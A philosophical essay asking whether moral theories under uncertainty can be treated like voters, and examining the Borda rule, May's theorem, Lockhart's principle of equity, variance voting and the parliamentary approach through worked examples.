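# Are moral theories under uncertainty like voters in an election?

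## Moral uncertainty and the proposal to let theories vote

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory or principle is correct, even when one knows the ordinary facts. A doctor may know exactly what a drug will do but not whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a patient's. Philosophers have offered several rules for choosing under moral uncertainty, and one family of rules comes from the study of elections. The uncertain person treats each moral theory she takes seriously as a voter, counts its ranking of her options as a ballot, weights the ballot by her confidence in the theory, and chooses the winning option.

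People usually defend an election rule by arguing, for example, that it treats voters fairly or makes good use of what they know. Moral theories are not people, so it is an open question which of the usual defences still work when the voters are theories. The answer matters in practice because different voting rules lead to different recommendations about how to act.

The problem is much older than the proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, theologians debated it in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century, and most of the sustained work was done after 2000.

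### One dinner, two moral views

Alice can spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) stipulate that she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

Suppose Alice wavers between two views. On the demanding view, strangers have strong claims on her, and buying the nets is much the better choice. On the lenient view, those claims are weak, and she has slightly more reason to enjoy the dinner. Suppose her *credence*, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, is 0.4 in the demanding view and 0.6 in the lenient one. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a view is how strongly that view favours it. Alice's uncertainty doesn't affect choiceworthiness on either view, but it does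 affect *appropriateness*. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. So the nets can be the more appropriate purchase even if the dinner is more choiceworthy on the view Alice finds more likely.

Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, deny that moral uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. They think this depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on the person's beliefs about morality. Their opponents often respond with an easy case. Suppose Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is morally better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering the foie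 gras seems like a mistake of some kind even if animal welfare doesn't matter.

Alice's case is harder, because her two views pull in opposite directions. The default method for such cases is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. For each option, take its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiply by the credence in that theory, and add up the products:

expected choiceworthiness of A = c(T₁) × CW₁(A) + c(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

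Here c(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. Suppose the nets are 10 units better than the dinner on the demanding view, and the dinner is 2 units better than the nets on the lenient one. If the worse option is set at zero on each view, the nets score 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the dinner scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Alice should therefore buy the nets, even though she thinks the dinner is probably the better choice. People reason the same way when they insure a house that probably won't burn down, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

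### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Alice could calculate that sum only if each view gave amounts and she could compare the amounts on one view with those on the other.

A *merely ordinal theory* fails the first demand because it ranks options without fixing how much better one is than another. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), an Oxford doctoral thesis that contains an early version of the voting proposal, defines such theories mathematically. If a set of scores represents a merely ordinal theory, so does any other set that keeps the same order. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 therefore carry the same information as scores of 100, 1 and 0. The scores of a *cardinal* theory can be changed only by multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant, which preserves the ratios between differences. Kant's ethics is a plausible example of a merely ordinal theory. It ranks murder as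 worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need. But MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the step from lying to murder is bigger than the step from not helping to lying. Calculating an expected value requires the sizes of those steps, so anyone with some credence in Kant's ethics can't calculate one across all the theories she takes seriously.

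Cardinal theories can still lack a common unit. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism requires it, but it may be unclear which theory has more at stake. In Alice's case, multiplying every number on the lenient view by 4 leaves that view unchanged as a cardinal theory. But the dinner now scores 4.8 against 4 for the nets, so the recommendation flips, as it does whenever the lenient view's gap exceeds 6⅔. Nothing in either view settles whether the gap is really above or below 6⅔, or whether there is a fact of the matter.

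Two theories can agree on a case without giving us a stable way to compare their units of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so one could try using the value of saving one such person as the shared unit. But the resulting exchange rate depends on which person is chosen. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a sixteen-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian count and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian count. For a sixty-four-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about half a unit, so the number of utilitarian units per prioritarian unit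 nearly doubles.

Some other attempts to build a common scale start from the idea that each theory should have equal influence in proportion to its credence. But many philosophers thought the difficulty of building such a scale was insurmountable. Derek Parfit described it as fatal to the whole project, and John Broome suggested it was devastating.

Two rules that need no amounts seemed to remain. *My Favourite Theory* is to follow the single theory in which one has most credence. *My Favourite Option* is to choose the option most likely to be right, counting the credence of every theory that permits it. The two rules can give different verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. Then she learns that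 utilitarianism has two subtly different versions, and she gives each 30 per cent. Both versions still require the killing, but the theory that forbids it is now her single most credible theory. Under My Favourite Theory, she should therefore no longer kill, because of a distinction that makes no difference to the case. It is as if the largest party in a parliament lost power because its members had registered under two names. My Favourite Option avoids this problem, since 60 per cent of Sophie's credence still favours killing.

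### Theories in the place of voters

MacAskill's solution drew on *social choice theory*, the formal study of how to combine many individuals' rankings or utilities into one decision. Economists in this field had faced the same two obstacles for decades. They too deal with people who rank options without measuring how much they prefer them, and they too doubt whether anyone can compare one person's gain with another's. MacAskill published the argument as an article in 2016, and the third chapter of the 2020 book restates it.

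The book takes its framework from the economist Amartya Sen. A *social welfare functional*, in Sen's sense, is a rule that takes in everybody's utility function and returns a single "social" one. Adding up everyone's utility is one such rule. Another is maximin, which ranks states of society by how well off their worst-off member is. MacAskill and colleagues then match the two fields item by item:

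| Social choice theory | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Individuals | First-order moral theories |
| Individual utility | Choiceworthiness function |
| Social welfare functional | Theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty |
| Utilitarianism | Maximizing expected choiceworthiness |

"First-order" here describes theories about what is right, such as utilitarianism, as opposed to theories about how to act when unsure which of those is true. The last row pairs two rules that add things up. Utilitarianism sums utilities across people, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness sums choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by credence. The first rule needs utilities that can be compared between people, and the second needs choiceworthiness that can be compared between theories. When social choice theorists have only rankings, their subject is roughly the theory of voting, so MacAskill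 and colleagues look for a suitable voting rule to use when moral theories supply only rankings.

Voting is therefore a fallback in their scheme. They would still have Alice maximize expected choiceworthiness where theories supply comparable amounts. They also grant that theories differ from ordinary voters in some respects, most obviously in not all counting equally. They account for this difference by using credence as a voting weight, much as a country's population affects its number of votes in the European Council.

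### The judge and the crowd

The case that is meant to show the advantage of voting goes like this. Julia is a judge in a murder trial, and she is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent. A crowd outside is desperate for a conviction. If she acquits him the crowd will riot and several people will die. She has three options:

- A: find Smith guilty, after which the crowd will go home peacefully.
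- B: call for a retrial. Smith will then go free at a later date, when a riot is much less likely.
- C: find Smith innocent now.

Julia has credence in three moral theories, all of them ordinal, meaning that they rank her options without measuring how much better one is than another. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, because the theory she finds most credible, at 35 per cent, ranks conviction first. She should also convict under My Favourite Option, which selects the option most likely to be right. Each theory ranks a different option first, so the chances of being right are 35 per cent for A (conviction), 34 for B and 31 for C.

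MacAskill and colleagues think this is the wrong answer and propose the *Borda rule* instead. Each theory gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The rule multiplies these points by the credence in the theory, adds the results across theories, and selects the option with the highest total.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
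| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | A>B>C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34% | B>C>A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C>B>A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Credence-weighted total** | | | **70** | **134** | **96** |

The retrial gets 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134. Acquittal gets 34 × 1 + 31 × 2 = 96, and conviction gets 35 × 2 = 70, so the option that both of the simpler rules chose comes last. (The book's official scoring subtracts the number of options ranked above from the number ranked below. That turns the totals into 68, −8 and −60 and leaves the order alone. The subtraction earns its keep when a theory has ties, because it stops some theories from getting more voting power than others on arbitrary grounds.)

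Conviction does so badly because theories that together hold 65 per cent of Julia's credence rank it last, while she is certain that the retrial is at least second best. The retrial is also only one percentage point less likely than conviction to be the best option. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option take no account of this because they use only first-place rankings.

The case seems to be a strong argument against those two rules, though perhaps not quite as strong as it looks. Most readers will feel that convicting an innocent man is an atrocity. That is a judgment about magnitude, which is information a merely ordinal theory lacks, and it may be part of why readers are drawn to the retrial.

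The case gives very little support to the Borda rule in particular. In pairwise contests, the retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so any rule that picks the winner of all such contests will also choose it. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer Borda to those rules for other reasons. The Borda rule also uses the same arithmetic as expected choiceworthiness, with places in the ranking standing in for amounts. If the utilitarian theory's scores were 100, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, its ranking would be the same, but conviction would win with 3,500 points. The result therefore depends heavily on the even spacing between places, and a defender of the rule needs to explain why the spacing should be even when the theories themselves have none.

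Gustafsson, who used to defend My Favourite Theory, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory to which the person gives any credence. He finds that My Favourite Option and the Borda rule have the same problem.

### Shared form and shared justification

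Two claims about the comparison with voting are easy to confuse. One is that choosing under moral uncertainty has the same mathematical form as choosing by election. The other is that the reasons for using a particular voting rule in elections also apply to moral uncertainty.

The first claim is true, once credences are used as weights. In both problems a rule takes a list of weighted rankings and returns a single ranking, so a theorem about such rules holds whatever the rankings represent. For example, a proof that no rule can satisfy a certain set of conditions applies to theories as well as to citizens. But a theorem only helps someone choose a rule if she has a reason to want the conditions it mentions. In an election, that reason tends to involve what the voters deserve or what they know. The case for letting theories vote depends on whether there is a similar reason when the voters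 are theories, which no theorem can establish.

Even among human voters, two decisions can have the same formal structure but call for different procedures. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, compares friends choosing a restaurant with doctors choosing a treatment. In both groups, each person ranks the alternatives, and a rule must combine the rankings into one. But the friends want a procedure that treats each of them fairly, and none of their preferences is correct or incorrect. The doctors all want the patient to live, and only one of the two treatments will work. Suppose two junior doctors each have a 70 per cent chance of picking the right treatment and a specialist has an 85 per cent chance. If their errors are independent, majority voting picks the right treatment about 84.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the specialist alone. The group should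 therefore ignore the juniors, and Mulligan holds that they would have no legitimate complaint, though friends would have one if the same person always chose the restaurant.

It helps to add a third purpose to Mulligan's two. Voting may be for treating people fairly, settling a conflict of interests, or finding the truth, and each purpose needs a different kind of voter. Treating people fairly requires *claimants*, who are wronged if the procedure disregards them. Settling a conflict requires *parties*, who have something to gain or lose from the outcome. Finding the truth requires *witnesses*, whose ballots are evidence about the right answer. A citizen is often all three, which may be why people who defend elections seldom say which purpose they mean.

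The purpose of a vote can also change while the voters stay the same. Mulligan describes a town with $10 million to spend on culture, where some residents want better libraries and others want a ballet company. This looks like a clash of preferences. Then an alderman suggests asking which project would make the city happier. That question has a correct answer, and each ballot becomes an estimate of it, even though the voters and alternatives haven't changed. The correct answer may not be the project that most people wanted for themselves.

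Any of the three could support a retrial in Julia's case. One could argue that a conviction disregards most of her credence, that a retrial is a settlement no theory ranks last, or that the theories taken together are evidence for a retrial. MacAskill and colleagues describe the problem of moral uncertainty as finding the "best compromise" among theories with competing recommendations, wording that suggests parties to a dispute. But they object to My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option because these rules discard information relevant to the decision, and that objection doesn't depend on treating theories as parties.

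The same ambiguity appears in machine ethics research that uses the framework. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate aggregation over moral uncertainty from aggregation over people, and insist that choosing the procedure is itself a normative decision. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, show why the separation matters. They adopt the formal setup of the 2020 book, a set of theories and a credence for each, and describe the aim of such work as aggregating "fairly and democratically". For most of the paper, a credence of 0.5 means that half of a population endorses the theory, but in a footnote they allow that it may instead express one individual's confidence.

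Szabo and Modgil's main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin, but not both. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to forecast well. Szabo and Modgil therefore attach a factor of only 0.1 to utilitarianism's assessment of that option, to lower its credence there. They conclude that the deontological assessment should take precedence even if a majority of people prefer utilitarianism. Discounting an unreliable witness in this way is sensible, and nobody loses anything by it if the original credence was one person's confidence. But if the credence was a share of the population, many people lose most of their vote on that option and should be given a reason.

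## Whether one can be unfair to a moral theory

A *procedural justification* of a voting rule defends it by how it treats the voters, whatever the outcome. Someone who loses a referendum may think the result was a mistake and still accept that the count was fair, because her ballot counted as much as anyone else's. The corresponding argument about moral uncertainty would be that Alice and Julia should let their theories vote because any other procedure treats some of the theories unfairly.

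### What voters can demand

For choices between two alternatives, the mathematician Kenneth May turned the idea of equal treatment into a theorem in 1952. Each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and a rule declares x the winner, y the winner or a tie. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) gives his three conditions in plain terms:

- *Anonymity*: if any two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
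- *Neutrality*: if all the supporters of x switch to y and all the supporters of y switch to x, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins outright.

Simple majority rule meets all three conditions, and no other rule does. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) includes a short proof. Suppose four voters favour x and four favour y. If everyone changed sides, neutrality would require the result to switch. But there would still be four ballots on each side, so anonymity would require the result to stay the same, and only a tie satisfies both requirements.

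Suppose five voters favour x, three favour y, and some rule lets y win or tie. By anonymity and neutrality, any alternative with three supporters against five must then at least tie. If two of x's supporters switch to y, positive responsiveness makes y the outright winner, since y was already winning or tied. But x now has three supporters against five, so it must at least tie. This contradiction shows that x must win when it leads by five to three, and the same reasoning works for any other lead.

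The theorem gives equal treatment an exact meaning, but justifying equal treatment of voters requires the moral premise that they have equal claims to a say. On John Broome's account, as *Treating Broome Fairly* explains it, fairness concerns people's claims to some good, and equal claims call for equal treatment. In an election, the good is influence over the result. A rule that ignored every ballot from one town would wrong the people there even if it picked the better candidate.

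Equal treatment has more than one formal definition, even among people. Suppose nine voters in three districts of three choose between x and y, and the alternative that carries two districts wins. If everyone votes at random, each voter has the same chance of casting a deciding ballot, a standard measure of voting power called the Banzhaf index. But x can win with only four of the nine ballots, two in each of two districts, and exchanging one of those ballots for a y ballot in the third district changes the result. The rule therefore violates anonymity even though it gives voters equal power. According to *Equitable voting rules* (2018), May's conclusion does not require full anonymity.

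Theories come with different credences, so anonymity can't apply to them directly. But we could treat each percentage point of credence as a voter. Anonymity then requires each point to count the same, whichever theory it belongs to. Alice has 60 points for the dinner and 40 for the bed nets, so if she accepts May's three conditions, she should go to the restaurant. The nets won by 4 to 1.2 when she could compare the amounts at stake, but votes don't include those amounts. She therefore needs a reason to accept the conditions other than a citizen's claim to an equal say, which theories don't have.

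### Lockhart's fair competition

Ted Lockhart nevertheless appealed to fairness in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the first book-length treatment of the subject in modern philosophy. He considered theories that give amounts of choiceworthiness but share no common unit. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, the decision-maker gives each theory's best available option the same top score and each theory's worst the same bottom score. (If all the options are equally right on some theory, they all get the top score.) She then maximizes expected choiceworthiness using the rescaled numbers.

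MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the principle with two equally credible theories and three options:

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Second theory, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

If we use the original numbers, C wins with an expected score of 50 to B's 49.5. If we multiply the first theory's numbers by 100, which doesn't change the cardinal theory they represent, A wins with 500 to B's 495. After Lockhart's rescaling, B wins with 9 points to 5 for each of the others. That seems sensible, since B is close to the best option on both theories. The Borda rule would produce a three-way tie, because it doesn't take into account how close B comes.

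Lockhart anticipated the charge that he had invented the principle just to make moral hedging possible. He replied that it was a principle of "fair competition among moral theories". Elections count every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels, and his principle does the same for theories.

Andrew Sepielli objected that this gets fairness wrong. MacAskill and colleagues, who credit him with the point, explain that fairness concerns how to treat people. Calling someone unfair to Kantianism might mean that her credence in it is too low. But once her credence is right, it is not unfair to Kantianism if other theories outweigh it. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, had already objected that the principle treats theories equally even when more is at stake according to one than another. A passionate voter and a lukewarm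 one each get one ballot because each has a claim to be counted. If theories have no such claims, it is hard to see why a theory on which little is at stake should count for as much as one on which a lot is.

A defender of Lockhart could say that the claims belong to the people a decision affects. If Alice disregards the demanding view and it turns out to be correct, the children she could have protected have a complaint against her. But their complaint is about malaria, and it is stronger the more they stand to lose. It would support giving a theory more influence when more is at stake according to that theory, which is the opposite of what Lockhart proposed.

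Sepielli's other main objection, in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), is that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary even if theories deserve equal treatment. The principle equalizes theories' best and worst scores, but one could instead equalize, for example, their best and average scores.

In 1970, Amartya Sen made a similar point about people. Some economists proposed to compare people's utilities by giving each person's worst alternative a 0 and her best a 1, and defended this as fair. Sen replied that other scales were just as symmetrical, such as one that gives the worst alternative a 0 and sets the *sum* of each person's utilities to 1. Since people do have claims to fair treatment, his objection shows that such claims don't settle which scale to use.

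The choice can decide the outcome. Take two more theories, again with equal credence:

| Option | Theory P | Theory Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Under Lockhart's principle the three options tie, because each scores 10 in total. Sen's alternative divides P's numbers by 19 and Q's by 11, and C wins with about 0.91, against 0.56 for B and 0.53 for A. If we instead equalize the gap between the best score and the average, as in Sepielli's example, A wins with about 2.73, against 2.61 for B and 1.58 for C. Each method applies the same instruction to both theories, so we can't choose between the methods by appealing to equal treatment.

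### Neutrality without claims

MacAskill and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that fairness can't show how much is really at stake on each theory, and that if a theory implies a decision is low-stakes, we should represent it that way. But they think equal treatment has a role when there is no fact about how the stakes compare. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. For some pairs of theories, there is no fact about how a unit of choiceworthiness on one compares with a unit on the other.
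2. A person with credence in both still has to decide, and to take both into account she must put them on some common scale.
3. Some scales hand nearly every decision to one of the two theories.
4. She should stay neutral about which theory is correct, apart from her credences, so she should avoid scales that favour one side.
5. She should therefore use a scale on which a theory's influence across many decisions depends only on her credence in it.

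They call this conclusion the principle of *equal say*. In this version, a person who violates the principle makes the mistake of letting an arbitrary choice of unit bias her decision, but she wrongs nobody.

Their example for the third step is a choice between total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values wellbeing per person. The two often conflict about population. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider a policy that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism requires the policy and average utilitarianism forbids it.

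Suppose the world has 8 billion people, each with wellbeing w. The policy raises total wellbeing by 8 billion × w and lowers average wellbeing by w/2. One way to compare these amounts is to assume that the theories agree about a world containing only the decision-maker, where total and average wellbeing are the same. A unit of average wellbeing then counts as much as a unit of total wellbeing, so the stakes are 16 billion times higher for total utilitarianism. The decision-maker should then adopt the policy unless she is almost certain that total utilitarianism is false.

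She could instead assume that the theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Each unit of average wellbeing is then worth 10¹⁰⁰ units of total wellbeing, and the stakes are more than 10⁸⁹ times higher for average utilitarianism. If she used a world of 16 billion people, the stakes would be equal, but only for this policy and this starting population.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Neutrality, one of May's own conditions, is similar. It forbids a voting rule from favouring one option over another, and the options could be a bridge and a tunnel. A rule biased towards the bridge would prejudge the question that people are voting on, even though it would do the tunnel no wrong. So there can be good reasons to treat things symmetrically even when they have no claim to fair treatment.

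It is less clear that uncertainty requires equal say. Alice's credences already express her uncertainty about which view is correct, and an unlikely possibility can have a large influence on a decision without any bias, as the possibility of a fire does when someone insures a house. So unequal influence is a problem only when it has no basis. The one-person scale does seem to give total utilitarianism influence that has no basis. But if there is no fact that total utilitarianism has more at stake, there is also no fact that the stakes are equal, so a scale that equalizes them has no basis in the theories either.

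The argument therefore seems to rest on something like the *principle of indifference*, the principle that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish between them. A familiar problem is that the results of applying it depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose all we know about a factory is that it makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If we are indifferent about edge length, the chance that the next cube's edge is under 1 centimetre is one half, but if we are indifferent about volume, which can be anything up to 8 cubic centimetres, the chance is one eighth. Theories P and Q raise the same problem, because equalizing one feature of their scores can leave another unequal.

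The wording of the one-person scale, "Let the two theories agree wherever exactly one person exists", also gives neither theory special treatment. We can call the scale partisan only by looking at its effects on the decisions people actually face. So MacAskill and colleagues need a way to measure a theory's influence, and they have to say which decisions to measure it over.

Someone who finds no fact about how the stakes compare could also decline to rank options whenever the ranking depends on the scale. The dinner and the nets would then both be permissible for Alice if her two views lacked a common unit, and neither view would be favoured. MacAskill and colleagues reasonably want a method that tells her what to do. But wanting guidance is separate from being neutral between the views, and their argument depends on both.

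In *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, a review of the book, Rosenqvist (2024) doubts that a decision-maker needs a special method for merely ordinal theories. He imagines a person who believes only that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context. This belief is too vague to guide a decision, so she should either make it more precise or ignore it in practice. Nobody would expect a theory of moral uncertainty to accommodate it as it stands. Rosenqvist suggests that ordinal theories should likewise be revised so that a decision-maker can maximize expected choiceworthiness.

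I'd expect a Kantian to resist the comparison.

Kant's ethics, unlike a vague belief, might be complete even though it contains no amounts. Adding them would replace the theory a person has credence in with a different one. It also wouldn't help with average and total utilitarianism, which already supply amounts. Still, Rosenqvist questions whether voting rules have a role here at all, while some other critics of the Borda rule only propose a different voting rule.

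### What to equalize

A decision-maker who accepts equal say has to rule out some methods. Theories P and Q are mirror images, since turning P's scores upside down gives Q's. MacAskill and colleagues think it very plausible that mirror-image theories should have equally large differences between options, in opposite directions. Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives both fail this test, which is why they produced winners where Lockhart's principle produced a tie.

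Lockhart's principle passes, but MacAskill and colleagues reject it because of a different case. They imagine a person with 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Her other 99 per cent is in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than saving 10 billion lives and nothing is worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If she gives both theories the same best and worst scores across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. On this principle she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale, while the utilitarian theory puts most of them near the middle.

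Their own proposal, *variance voting*, rescales the theories so that they all have the same *variance* (the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean) and then maximizes expected choiceworthiness. They give two arguments that equal say requires this.

According to one argument, theories whose scores have the same variance have the same say. It starts from a uniform theory, on which all options are equally good. Such a theory has no say, because it never affects a decision. We can then measure another theory's say by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with one option's score on each axis. For a theory with scores of 4 and 1, the nearest uniform theory gives both options the mean, 2.5, and the distance between the two points is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. For any fixed number of options, this distance is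 proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with the same variance are equally far from their nearest uniform theories.

The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. If we start with no information about how a person will divide her credence among theories, and raise her credence in one theory slightly, her choices should get better by that theory's standards. The size of the improvement measures that theory's voting power. Cotton-Barratt proved that only equalizing variance makes this improvement the same for every theory, provided the decision-maker uses the same scale to make the choices and to measure the improvement.

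Both arguments depend on further assumptions. The geometric argument, for example, measures distance in a straight line. If we measured it by the largest difference on any single option instead, the distance to the nearest uniform theory would be half the gap between the best and worst scores, and giving theories equal say would mean using Lockhart's scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that reasonable assumptions can support several methods. Under the distance approach, these include equalizing the variance, the range from best to worst, or the average distance from the median. Under the voting-power approach, they include equalizing the variance or the average difference between pairs of options. They tentatively favour variance because it appears on both lists and follows from what they consider the most natural assumptions.

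Others have drawn different rules from the same idea. Leicht (2023) claims that a method gives theories equal say if it gives each one a fixed total of choiceworthiness to distribute across the options. This method resembles the scale Sen mentioned to show that the 0-to-1 scale was arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies a similar principle, called Proportional Say, to AI systems and notes that the principle has several possible mathematical interpretations.

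The disagreement can affect what someone should do. Return to the murderer at the door, but now suppose that the person has 40 per cent credence in absolutism and 60 per cent in utilitarianism. She has four options, and the utilitarian scores are her family's chances of survival:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Absolutist score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie convincingly | 1 | 0 |
| Say nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
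| Lie clumsily | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 1 |

If she equalizes the best and worst scores within this decision, she should say nothing, because silence scores 0.7 and the convincing lie scores 0.6. If she equalizes variance, she should lie, because the lie scores about 1.70 and silence about 1.65.

Suppose she realizes that she couldn't manage a clumsy lie, so only three options remain. She had no reason to choose the clumsy lie anyway, since silence is at least as good on both theories. But removing it increases the variance of the utilitarian scores and reduces that of the absolutist scores, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian differences and stretches the absolutist ones. Silence now wins under variance voting, by about 1.58 to 1.47. In a 2013 article, Sepielli raises this kind of problem for Lockhart, whose principle can also make the ranking of two actions depend on which others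 are available.

She could avoid the reversal by fixing the scale across many decisions instead of rescaling for each one. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to rescale for each decision, though they say they are not confident about it, partly because a person can roughly estimate the variance of the options in front of her but hardly that of all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a scale fixed across many decisions. They prove that any such statistical method, if applied within each decision, can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A in three separate choices. But Sepielli argues that comparing theories across all conceivable situations has serious flaws too.

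For Alice, this choice matters more than the choice between Lockhart's principle and variance voting. She has only two options, so either method makes the gap between the dinner and the nets equally large on both views if she applies it to this decision alone. The dinner then wins by 60 to 40, as it does under May's theorem. If she instead fixes the scale across many decisions, the gap can be larger on the demanding view than on the lenient one, and she should buy the nets if it is more than one and a half times as large.

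## Whether deciding under moral uncertainty is a compromise between parties

MacAskill and colleagues describe both social choice and moral uncertainty as a search for the "best compromise", but the word has two senses. Two siblings who inherit a house compromise when each gives something up to get the other's consent. A mid-priced car can also be a compromise, between cost and comfort, but this kind doesn't require anyone's consent. The retrial in Julia's case is a compromise of the second kind because it does fairly well on every theory she takes seriously, and MacAskill and colleagues can recommend it without treating the theories as parties. Other philosophers do model theories as negotiating parties, and this leads some of them to quite different advice.

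### Why people compromise

Suppose two siblings each own half of a house, and one wants to sell it while the other wants to keep it. Neither can act alone, and whoever gets overruled loses something she cares about. They will also have to deal with each other for decades.

None of this is true of moral theories. Kantianism loses nothing when someone ignores it, and it can't block her decision or resent her afterwards. If the siblings agree to rent the house out, each gets part of what they wanted. But rival moral theories can't all be true, and partly following a false theory isn't worth anything in itself. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true may still have good reason to choose a middle option, because she wants to avoid doing something terrible. But that is a reason to hedge, and people can hedge without any parties to compromise between, as they do against bad weather.

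The parties could be parts of the person deciding. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to being pulled in different directions by different parts of oneself. On this picture, somebody does have to live with the result. But the strength of the pull may not match the person's credence. Someone who left a strict religion might give it 1 per cent credence and still feel awful whenever he breaks its dietary rules. The rules deserve a lot of weight if he wants peace with himself, but only the weight of a 1 per cent possibility if he wants to do what is right. All the proposals below use credence, so they can't be justified as ways of keeping peace within oneself.

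### A parliament of moral theories

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea that a morally uncertain person should act as if her moral theories had sent delegates to a parliament. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives each theory seats in proportion to her credence in it, so a theory with 40 per cent credence gets 40 delegates out of 100. A delegate's interests are its theory's judgments of how choiceworthy each option is. Before voting, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals.

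Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Delegates who fail to agree therefore face a lottery. Under majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49, but the lottery gives even a large bloc a reason to make concessions, because every vote against it adds to its chance of losing.

But the person never holds the lottery. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that chance will decide, and then the option with the most votes wins, which stops her from acting on an option that hardly any delegate supports. Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would eventually notice. Among real people it would also be a fraud, since a minority of ten that made no deal would think it had a 10 per cent chance when it had none. The trick is harmless in an imaginary parliament because there is nobody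 to defraud. But Newberry and Ord count protection from the tyranny of the majority as an advantage of their system, and in an imaginary parliament there is nobody to tyrannize either.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about vertebrates and favour linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and favour lentil curry. The other twenty follow a rule against eating pork and accept either the linguine or the curry. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which Kira is 50 per cent confident is permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

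That prediction seems doubtful, because the linguine is at least the second choice of 90 delegates, and the ten who strongly object to it have only ten votes to trade. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little structure to yield a formal result.

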